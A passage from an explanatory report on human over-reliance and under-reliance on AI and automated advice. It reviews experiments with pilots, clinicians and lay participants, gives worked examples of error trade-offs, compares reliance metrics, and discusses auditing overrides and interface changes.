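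The same point holds for adjustments of different sizes. Let *a* be the amount a person adds to the model's forecast, and *e* the amount by which the outcome exceeds that forecast. The squared error is *e*² without the adjustment and (*e* − *a*)² with it. On average, the adjustment therefore reduces the squared error only if

*b* = average(*e* × *a*) / average(*a*²) > ½

If *b* is 1, the adjustments are about the right size. If *b* is between 0 and 1, they contain information but are too large, and the best correction is to multiply them by *b*, which is 0.4 in the promotion example. If *b* is 0, the adjustments are noise and the company should ignore them.

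In a 2025 analysis, Fildes and colleagues found that a procedure for removing bias from planners' adjusted forecasts made them more accurate, which suggests that this kind of correction is practical. A company may therefore not have to choose between accepting its planners' adjustments in full and banning them.

The harm a random adjustment does depends on its size. If a model's errors are typically about 100 units, random changes of 10 units raise the typical error to only about 100.5, but random changes of 50 raise it to about 112. Planners who make small changes to a forecast for no good reason therefore mostly waste time. A judge choosing between release and detention can't make a small adjustment, so an override based on a weak hunch changes the decision as much as one based on strong evidence.

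An override is most likely to add information if the person can point to a relevant fact that the model lacked, and if past overrides made for similar reasons beat the model. Companies can check both conditions only if planners record why they changed each forecast. In a survey that Fildes and Goodwin describe, 69% of companies said they recorded these reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

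## Is over-reliance the more common error?

Which error is more common depends on how accurate the system is. People often follow wrong advice from a machine, and in several experiments they followed at least half of it. But an accurate system gives little wrong advice, so its users can make more mistakes by rejecting correct advice than by following wrong advice. Many experiments on over-reliance gave people far more wrong advice than a good system would.

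### Early experiments on automation bias

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues ran many of the early experiments on automation bias in the 1990s. In one, described in Skitka's NASA report *Automation*, 80 students used a simple flight simulator and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges were always accurate.

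The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed 41% of them, and students without it missed 3%. Skitka calls these misses omission errors. The aid also gave six instructions that the other instruments contradicted, and students followed 65% of them. She calls following such an instruction a commission error.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. If the gains and losses per event had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped being useful if it had failed on about 20 events.

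The students also underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but their average estimate was 81%. People can therefore over-rely on a machine without overestimating it.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), nearly all the pilots in one simulator study shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they had five other indicators to check. Afterwards they said the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report in *Automation Bias* that pilots also tended to "remember" supporting signs that had not been there. Pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect.

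*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists were just as easy to mislead. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

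These figures compare right suggestions only with wrong ones, so they don't show how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made with no suggestion.

### Recent experiments with doctors and nurses

Doctors may keep following a wrong AI even when their own patients' results contradict it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 223 physicians to each treat 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. The physicians saw a meaningless AI label describing each patient as either highly or less sensitive to a drug.

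In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether they were labelled highly sensitive or less sensitive to it. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of those labelled less sensitive. Each physician had 30 patients with the less sensitive label, so treating them less often led to about five fewer recoveries per physician.

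The second experiment involved 118 physicians, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 out of 100 for the first group and 47 for the second, although the correct rating for both was zero.

In the first experiment, the physicians left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little chance to see how such patients did without the drug. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and probably assumed that someone had tested the system. Since the labels never contained useful information, the experiment could detect over-reliance but not under-reliance.

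Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) looked for both over-reliance and under-reliance in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. They showed 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short fictional cases, each with an AI recommendation. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants learned after each case whether the AI had been right, but still accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%). They rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%). The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so participants may have actually rejected as few as 62 right recommendations.

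Training in AI doesn't fully protect doctors from wrong advice. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course diagnosed six written cases. All could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, wrong advice lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

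The trial had no group working without AI, so it shows that physicians did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not that they would have done better with no advice.

Another trial suggests that doctors can also underuse a language model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians using conventional resources. The physicians may have rejected good suggestions or not known how to get them from the model.

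### Counting both errors in the same people

A few experiments allow a direct comparison of the two errors. This table converts their results to errors per 1,000 decisions. Some figures are estimates from published percentages.

| Study | How often the AI was right | Right advice refused, per 1,000 | Wrong advice accepted, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhury and colleagues (clinical cases) | 48% | 78 | 262 |
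| *AI, Take the Wheel* (trivia) | 59% | about 15 | at most 7 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 75% | 208 | 153 |
| Küper and colleagues (skin lesions) | 79% | about 230 | about 15 |

Over-reliance was the more frequent error only in the study by Choudhury and colleagues, where most of the advice was wrong. If clinicians responded at the same rates to an AI that was right 90% of the time, then of every 1,000 recommendations, they would reject about 148 right ones and accept 50 wrong ones. The two errors would be equally common if the AI were right about 75% of the time.

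The table counts errors in two ways. In the trivia and skin-lesion studies, people answered before seeing the advice, so the table counts only cases where the advice could have corrected or misled them. The other two rows count every right recommendation that people rejected and every wrong one they accepted. Some people who accepted wrong advice in those two rows would have been wrong without it.

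The trivia row puts the error rates given earlier, 3.9% and 1.7%, on a common scale. The nine teams started with the right answer on 43% of questions. On another 38%, they were wrong but at least one of their two AI teammates had the right answer. The teams missed 3.9% of those chances, or about 15 questions per 1,000, and lost 1.7% of their initially right answers, or about 7 per 1,000.

Despite these low rates, teams failed to correct a wrong answer 64.5% of the time when one AI agreed with it and the other had the right answer. Teams that had the right answer abandoned it more than 10% of the time when both AIs agreed on a wrong one. Agreement from an AI can therefore cause both under-reliance and over-reliance.

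### Do people with AI beat the better of the two alone?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have twice pooled experiments that compare people, AI and the two together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), they analysed 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

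Combining people with AI beat either alone when people were more accurate than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (−0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, and people with AI help reached 69%. For identifying birds in photographs, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

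In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the person could do as well as the AI by accepting all its answers. The shortfall of 0.54 therefore means that, on average, people did more harm than good when they departed from the AI's answers.

The pattern has persisted with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI's performance alone, the combination did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (−0.35).

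The AI agents used for the update may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each step. Few of the experiments tested the AI alone, and those that did may not be typical. Choosing the better of the two after seeing the results also makes the comparison slightly too strict, because the better score is more likely to have benefited from luck.

### Why the findings conflict

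Part of the disagreement is between studies of what people think and of what they do. Many results in the algorithm-aversion reviews concern attitudes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) found that 41 of the 57 healthcare studies that measured trust did so mainly by asking people. But people don't always act on their attitudes. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor their ratings of the reliability of the AI in the experiment predicted how often they gave the drug. Participants in the study by Choudhury and colleagues reported trusting the wrong recommendations less than the right ones, yet accepted half of the wrong ones.

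Experimenters also plant many errors. The advice was wrong for 30% of the later mammograms, 52% of the nurses' cases and half of the cases in the Pakistani trial's error group. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with ChatGPT-5.1, planted errors in three of six cases. Planting errors gives a trial enough of them to study. If 44 physicians each diagnosed six cases with an AI that was wrong 2% of the time, they would see only about five wrong recommendations in total.

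Studies that plant errors show how people respond to wrong advice, but not how often they would get it in ordinary work. These studies may even understate how often people accept wrong advice from a good system, because people who see many mistakes have reason to become careful, but may stop checking a system they have seen succeed hundreds of times.

Reliance also depends partly on when people see the AI's advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI if they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgment. Vinas and colleagues showed physicians the AI's label first, which favours over-reliance, while the dermatologists in the skin-lesion study could accept the AI's correction only by reversing an answer they had just given, which favours under-reliance.

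Some of the conflict comes from how researchers calculate the rates. Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study accepted 50% of wrong recommendations, and these errors made up 26% of all their decisions. They rejected 16% of correct recommendations, which made up 8% of all decisions. The share of wrong advice that people accept helps predict how they will respond to the next mistake, but researchers need the number of cases of each error to find out which does more harm.

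### A worked example

Suppose a person decides 1,000 cases and would get 70% of them right alone. An AI gets 90% right, and its mistakes are independent of the person's. The AI is right in 270 of the 300 cases the person would get wrong, so it has 270 chances to correct them. It is wrong in 70 of the 700 cases the person would get right, so it has 70 chances to mislead them.

Suppose the person makes the wrong choice in 40% of the cases in each group. They then get 108 cases wrong by refusing correct advice and 28 by accepting incorrect advice. If the AI is only 60% accurate, the same person gets 72 cases wrong by refusing correct advice and 112 by accepting incorrect advice.

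| AI's accuracy | Chances to correct | Chances to mislead | Lost to under-reliance | Lost to over-reliance | Final number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 180 | 280 | 72 | 112 | 696 |
| 70% | 210 | 210 | 84 | 84 | 742 |
| 90% | 270 | 70 | 108 | 28 | 834 |
| 99% | 297 | 7 | 119 | 3 | 875 |

The person is equally prone to both errors in every row. As the AI improves, mistakes from over-reliance almost disappear and mistakes from under-reliance increase. With the 60% system, the person does slightly worse than without AI. With the 99% system, the person gets 175 more cases right than without AI, but 115 fewer than the AI would alone.

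If a person has accuracy *h* and an AI has accuracy *m*, the AI can correct the person in a share (1 − *h*) × *m* of cases and mislead them in a share *h* × (1 − *m*). The first share exceeds the second by *m* − *h*. If people are as likely to reject a correction as to accept a misleading answer, under-reliance causes more mistakes than over-reliance whenever the AI is more accurate than they are.

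People and AI often find the same cases difficult, so their mistakes may not be independent. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes the correlation between their errors in its mathematical model for this reason. Suppose that the 90% accurate AI and the person are both wrong in 70 cases instead of 30. The AI can then correct the person in 230 cases and mislead them in 30. There are fewer chances for both under-reliance and over-reliance, but still 200 more for under-reliance.

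The assumption that people are equally prone to both errors is less certain. With the 90% system, over-reliance would cause more errors than under-reliance if people accepted wrong advice at more than 3.9 times the rate at which they rejected correct advice. A person who rejected 10% of corrections and accepted 50% of misleading answers would get 27 cases wrong through under-reliance and 35 through over-reliance, but would still get 908 of the 1,000 cases right, slightly more than the AI alone.

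### Rare disasters and shared errors

Counting cases treats every mistake as equally harmful. In the example with the 90% system, over-reliance does more total harm if its average mistake is more than about four times as bad as that of under-reliance. That is plausible in some settings. For example, a pilot who shuts down a working engine because of a false fire message may turn a normal flight into an emergency. But refusing advice can be just as disastrous, as the Überlingen collision showed, so over-reliance isn't always the greater danger.

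Small experiments cannot show how often disasters happen. The Pakistani trial included 264 decisions. If nobody makes a certain mistake in that many decisions, its true rate could still be about 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with similar confidence would take about 30,000 decisions without the mistake.

When many people rely on the same AI, they can also all make the same mistake. Suppose two doctors each miss 10% of cases, independently. If both examine every patient, they both miss only 1%. Now suppose they accept every answer from the same AI, which misses 5%. Each doctor is more accurate than before, but the second no longer catches cases the first missed, so together they miss 5% instead of 1%.

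A shared error may be easier to fix, because correcting the software once corrects it for everybody. But it can do great damage before anyone notices, as the household fault in Medicaid renewals and Robodebt did. So an organisation that relies on one system has more reason to test it and keep some independent checks than one would expect from an individual user's error rate.

### Loss of skill

People who rely on automation may get worse at the task, even if following the automation improves every decision they make now. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) described research indicating that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the thinking skills they need in unexpected situations.

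Some of the most direct medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They looked only at examinations that doctors performed without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after.

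The fall of 6 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain some of the fall. The study also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, because the AI may have helped doctors find more adenomas in the examinations where they used it.

If such a loss is real, it affects decisions made both with and without the AI. Suppose the accuracy of the person in the worked example falls from 70% to 64%, and they still make the wrong choice in 40% of each kind of disagreement. With the 90% system, they now get about 809 of 1,000 cases right instead of 834. When the system is unavailable, they get 640 right instead of 700.

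This can be a good reason to leave a reliable system off some of the time. If the person worked alone on 100 of the 1,000 cases, and that practice kept their accuracy at 70%, they would get about 821 right in total. That is 12 more than if they used the AI every time and lost some of their skill. The benefit depends on how much practice it takes to prevent the decline, which the Polish study did not measure.

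## How can reliance be measured?

The most direct way to measure reliance is to record what a person decides alone, what the system advises and what the person finally decides, and to check all three against the correct answer. Trust questionnaires and simple agreement rates leave out too much of this information. Scores based on all three records still need a benchmark, because a person who accepts all advice scores zero for resisting bad advice but may still make more correct decisions than someone more selective.

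### Why trust ratings and agreement rates mislead

People sometimes follow advice that they say they don't trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. Participants rated a consistently wrong chatbot 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet followed it on 61% of final trials. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) distrusted AI because it invented facts and was weak at mathematics, but still relied on it heavily.

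Behaviour can also change while trust stays the same. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI. When the AI highlighted the words behind its advice, people accepted 38.9% of its helpful corrections, compared with 29.6% without highlighting (*p* = 0.05). Average trust was 4.40 out of 7 with highlighting and 4.45 without.

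People's ratings of their own trust and reliance carry some information. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI followed its advice more often, but their answers explained only 18% of the variation in behaviour. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review, describes a three-question trust scale that predicted people's intention to rely on a system, but warns that a trust score alone cannot establish good judgment. The timing of the question may also matter. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that in earlier studies a general tendency to trust did not predict reliance, so the study asked about trust after each decision instead.

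The agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the system's advice, has a different weakness because it includes matches that would have occurred without the advice. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. If each case has two possible answers, they agree on 660 cases before the person sees any advice. An agreement rate of 66% would therefore be consistent with no reliance.

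In the other 340 cases, the AI could correct the person in 270 and mislead them in 70. The person accepts 162 of the corrections and 28 of the misleading suggestions, which raises the agreement rate to 85%. The person has still rejected 108 correct recommendations, though a manager might find the agreement rate reassuring.

### Counting changed decisions

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. In the example, it is 190 out of 340, or 56%. It doesn't show whether switching improved the person's answers. With the same 190 switches, the person would get 89% of all cases right if every switch were a correction, but only 75% if they followed all 70 misleading suggestions.

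For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice described earlier, which is how far a person moves their estimate toward the advice divided by the distance between their initial estimate and the advice. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints this fraction upside down, which would give a person who moved halfway a weight of 2 instead of 0.5.

The best weight to give the AI's estimate depends on how accurate the person and the AI are. If both are unbiased and their errors are independent, it is the variance of the person's errors divided by the sum of both variances. When the person's errors are typically 20 units and the AI's are typically 10, the weight is 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8. If the AI's errors are typically 40 units instead, the weight is 0.2. Someone who always moves halfway toward the AI's estimate relies too little on the first AI and too much on the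 second.

An average weight of 0.5 can also describe someone who adopts the advice completely half the time and ignores it otherwise. The measure can produce extreme values when the first estimate is close to the advice. For example, a person who guesses 100, is told 101 and settles on 103 gets a weight of 3.

### Two scores and a benchmark

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two scores for decisions with right and wrong answers. Relative AI reliance is the share of helpful corrections that the person accepts. Relative self-reliance is the share of misleading suggestions that the person resists. In the example, both scores are 0.6 (162/270 and 42/70). This table compares the person in the example with people who accept or refuse everything.

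| Measure | Person in the example | Accepts everything | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 85% | 100% | 66% |
| Switch fraction | 56% | 100% | 0% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 60% | 79% | 21% |
| Accuracy in all cases | 83.4% | 90% | 70% |

The person who accepts everything has the worst possible score for self-reliance and the best accuracy of the three. With this AI, final accuracy is

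63% + 27% × (relative AI reliance) + 7% × (relative self-reliance)

so accepting more corrections is worth almost four times as much as resisting more misleading advice. To count reliance as appropriate, Schemmer and colleagues require the person with AI to do better than either alone. In the example, that is impossible for anyone who accepts fewer than about 74% of the corrections, even if they resist every misleading suggestion.

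A perfect score of 1 on both measures is also usually unattainable. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person could learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no pattern. If all the AI's errors are random, the best a person can do is follow either their own judgement or the AI's advice, whichever is more accurate.

Even so, the two scores together show whether a person can tell good advice from bad. Someone who accepts 60% of all suggestions at random scores 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1. The scores in the example add up to 1.2, so the person is choosing somewhat better than chance.

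Researchers who report only one score can miss a trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples accepted helpful corrections more often than people who saw explanations based on features of the case. But they resisted misleading advice less often than people who saw no explanation. Suppose an explanation raises relative AI reliance by 0.1 and lowers relative self-reliance by 0.1. With the 90% accurate AI, the person gains 27 correct decisions per 1,000 and loses 7. With a 60% accurate AI, they gain 18 and lose 28.

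The share of trials in which people either accept good advice or reject bad advice can also be misleading. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised this share by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the researchers found no evidence that people had become better at telling good advice from bad. Because 75% of the advice was right, people could raise the share just by accepting advice more often.

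### Separating too little reliance from poor choices

Guo and colleagues' framework provides the missing benchmark, which is the best result a rational decision-maker could achieve by using the information in each case to choose between the person's answer and the AI's. Their baseline is to always follow whichever of the two is better overall, which gives 900 correct decisions in the example.

Suppose the screen marks each recommendation as confident or unsure. Of the 340 disagreements, 285 are marked confident, and the AI is right in 255 of them. The other 55 are marked unsure, and the AI is right in only 15. A rational decision-maker would follow the AI's confident recommendations and otherwise use the person's first answer.

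| Policy | Times it follows the AI in a disagreement | Correct decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI (baseline) | 340 | 900 |
| Follow the AI only when it is confident (benchmark) | 285 | 925 |
| Follow the AI 190 times, only when it is confident | 190 | 850 |
| The person's actual choices | 190 | 834 |

The person falls 91 correct decisions short of the benchmark. Guo and colleagues would attribute 75 of these to reliance loss, because even a rational decision-maker who followed the AI only 190 times would lose that many. The other 16 are discrimination loss, from following the AI in the wrong cases. Training this person to judge better when to follow the AI would therefore help much less than persuading them to follow it more often. To put different experiments on the same scale, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which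 is 25 here.

Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from the US law-school admission test with an AI of about equal ability. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance. The re-analysis found that people did rely on the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept, so telling people to trust it less would barely have helped.

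Another re-analysis looked at an experiment on fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would gain little from also seeing the participants' answers. This made the experiment a poor test of whether people and AI together can do better than either alone.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. If researchers treat each observed case as its own category, the calculation assumes that a rational decision-maker would know who was right every time. In the example, the benchmark would rise to 970, with a reliance loss of 80 and a discrimination loss of 56. The person would then appear much worse at choosing, although the decisions are the same. Guo and colleagues used this generous version in their main re-analyses and confirmed their conclusions with a stricter version that groups similar cases together.

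### What the scores depend on

Researchers still calculate under-reliance in different ways. The person in the example makes 108 mistakes by rejecting correct advice. That is 12% of all the correct advice they received, 32% of their initial disagreements with the AI and 40% of the cases in which the AI could have corrected them. A study could report any of these figures as the rate of under-reliance.

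The 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured reliance in different ways. Ten used only the advice and the final decision, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two assessed whether the AI's influence had been beneficial or harmful. Thirteen reported a measure called over-reliance and only eight reported one called under-reliance, although ten used relative AI reliance, which also captures under-reliance. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people or online crowd workers, and seven used simulated AI. Good measures of reliance therefore exist mainly for people with little expertise and little at stake.

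The choice of cases also affects the results. In Jones and colleagues' first two experiments, the final question was the one each participant had been least sure about, and the chatbot persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it. In the third, it was a question the participant had answered correctly and confidently, and the share persuaded in conversation fell to 42%. A hospital that tested staff only on difficult scans could therefore overestimate how readily they accept advice on ordinary ones.

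Schemmer and colleagues' experiment illustrates the same problem. Their AI was 86% accurate in general, but they chose the hotel reviews so that it was right on only half. Participants scored roughly 55% alone and would have scored 50% by accepting all the advice, so their 30% acceptance rate for corrections does not by itself show severe under-reliance.

Repeated advice can also change the answers people give before seeing it. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 46 participants diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with help from an AI. One version of the AI had learned from data with too many dengue cases, a fault called class imbalance. This version made it harder for participants to match their reliance to its accuracy, whereas they improved over time with the balanced version. The imbalance also reinforced base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little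 weight to how common each disease is.

The researchers noticed that earlier advice could influence participants' first answers in later cases. Someone who learns from a biased AI to suspect dengue may make the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in a later case, before seeing its advice. Schemmer and colleagues' scores would leave that case out because the person's first answer matched the AI's advice. Comparing participants' first answers with those of people who have never used the system would help reveal this influence.

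Chatbots often don't give a single recommendation that users can accept or reject. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a user may adopt one argument from an answer and reject its conclusion, or gradually change their mind over many messages. They suggest measuring how much of the chatbot's text remains in the user's final version, and tracking whether users open sources or ask follow-up questions. For advice whose effects take time, they recommend checking days or weeks later whether the user achieved their goal. Under-reliance would then mean that the user ignored the chatbot's advice and failed, but would have succeeded by following it. This is difficult to establish because nobody observes what would have happened if the user had followed the advice.

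### Auditing overrides at work

Hospitals and agencies rarely know what a staff member would have decided alone, but they can still learn a lot by reviewing overrides. The person in the example overrides the AI 150 times. The AI is right in 108 of these cases and the person in 42, so accepting all of the AI's advice would have led to 66 more correct decisions. This is the entire gap between the person's 834 correct final decisions and the AI's 900 correct recommendations. Reviewing overrides is enough to find it because the final decisions differ from the AI's only in those cases.

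The error rate among overrides should also be compared with the rate for random overrides. In the example, 72% of the person's overrides are wrong. Someone who overrode the AI at random would be wrong even more often, because the AI is right in 79% of initial disagreements. The person therefore has some ability to choose when to override, but overrides the AI far too often.

Overriding correct advice can also be reasonable, as when doctors in the earlier hospital example dismissed alerts after a negative laboratory test. Reviewers should therefore judge the override on the information available at the time, without knowing the outcome, before they check whether the advice was right. They should also examine a sample of accepted recommendations, because a review of overrides alone would miss the 28 misleading suggestions that the person followed.

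Response time can help identify advice that nobody read. If a message takes ten seconds to read and a nurse closes it after one, she can't have considered it fully, though she may already have known what it was about. Comparing responses to true and false alerts is more revealing. If staff dismiss both equally quickly and equally often, they are probably not using the content to decide. Any time limit for a response must allow for how quickly people can react, as in the radar study of collision warnings.

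Before introducing a system, an organisation can run it silently, recording its advice without showing it to staff. This shows how accurate the system and the staff are on local cases, and how often the system could correct or mislead them, but not how staff will respond to the advice. The organisation has to decide in advance what to do if a hidden alert suggests that someone is in immediate danger.

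After the launch, the organisation can keep running the AI silently on a small, random share of cases to see whether unaided performance is changing. Hiding good advice leads to more errors, though. If the organisation in the example hid the 90% accurate AI's advice in 5% of cases, it could expect about seven more wrong decisions per 1,000.

Using test cases with known answers means researchers don't have to wait for outcomes. To detect under-reliance, the test must include cases that people often get wrong and the system gets right. Deliberately wrong advice belongs in a simulation, where it can't harm a real patient or claimant. Even a fairly long test gives only a rough estimate for one person. With 100 cases like those in the example, the person would have about 27 chances to accept a correction, so a measured score of 0.6 would have a margin of error of about 0.18. A hospital could combine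 results across a department for a more reliable estimate, but this would hide differences between individuals.

To detect under-reliance in ordinary work, a hospital or agency would need to record the following.

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Every recommendation, including hidden ones, with its time and software version | To know what the system advised and when |
| Whether and when the person opened it | To separate unread advice from considered overrides |
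| The person's own judgment before seeing the advice, at least in a sample | To count the chances to correct or mislead them |
| The final decision and the action that followed | To find overrides, and cases where staff acted without opening an alert |
| The reason for each override, including any facts the system lacked | To judge whether the override was reasonable |
| The right answer, from follow-up or independent review | To establish who was right |
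| The likely harm from each type of error | To decide which mistakes matter most |

The right answer is usually the hardest of these to obtain because of the selective labels problem. The organisation should therefore choose overrides for review at random instead of waiting for complaints or serious incidents. It should also arrange follow-up checks, where safe and practical, for some of the people whose alerts staff dismissed.

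## Which training and design changes improve reliance?

Telling people the right answer soon after each decision is among the best-supported changes, and it leads them to rely more on good systems and less on bad ones. Most design changes instead raise or lower people's willingness to accept any advice, right or wrong. Clinicians in Kenya acted on far more of an AI's alerts after managers coached them and showed them how often they ignored it, but their clinics also improved the software at about the same time.

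### Checking both errors

A change that makes people more sceptical of AI can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured both errors for three common ways of presenting a language model's advice. In the study, 400 people in the United States answered two hard questions from the law-school admission test and estimated how many beans were in two jars, first alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The advice on the law-school questions was wrong about half the time.

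One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw the reasoning without the answer. The table shows the results for the law-school questions. Its last two columns apply these results to the person in the previous section's example, who is right 70% of the time when working alone.

| Advice shown | Accepted right advice | Resisted wrong advice | Right per 1,000 with a 90% accurate AI | Right per 1,000 with a 60% accurate AI |
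|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 839 | 662 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 861 | 705 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 814 | 687 |
| Answer left out | 58% | 63% | 831 | 701 |

Highlighting would lead to 25 more correct decisions per 1,000 with the weaker AI and 25 fewer with the accurate AI. These figures are rough illustrations, because the changes in how often people accepted correct advice were not statistically significant. Bo and colleagues also counted switching from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance, but this example excludes those switches.

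Only the reminder significantly improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong (*p* = 0.04), and only on the law-school questions. This is weak evidence because the researchers made many comparisons. The reminder was the same for right and wrong advice, so it couldn't show people which to accept, though it may have prompted them to check. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it. On the jar task, leaving out the final number reduced the share of people who moved towards helpful advice at all, from 91% to 67%.

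Self-reported confidence would be a poor measure of whether such changes work. On the law-school questions, participants' confidence rose more when they made the wrong choice about the advice than when they made the right one.

A campaign to improve staff attitudes to AI could reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians. Its most consistent findings were that clinicians' existing attitudes predicted how readily they accepted advice (10 of 11 studies) and that wrong advice worsened their performance (9 of 10). None of the studies tested whether clinicians with more favourable attitudes performed better. More favourable attitudes probably lead clinicians to accept more advice, whether right or wrong, whereas a more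 accurate AI gives them fewer wrong recommendations to accept.

### Practice with feedback

Jones and colleagues found that people adjusted to a chatbot's accuracy only if they learned the right answers. With feedback after each conversation, a chatbot with a record of right answers persuaded people 67% of the time, and one with a record of wrong answers 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

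People learned from the feedback which chatbot to trust, but not how to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In the first experiment, 123 students each discussed four questions with a chatbot and learned the right answer after each one. They then discussed a fifth question that they had been unsure about. For 24 students, a chatbot that had been right all four times argued for a wrong answer, and it persuaded 96% of them. Across all students, accuracy on the fifth question was 51% before the conversation and 47% afterwards.

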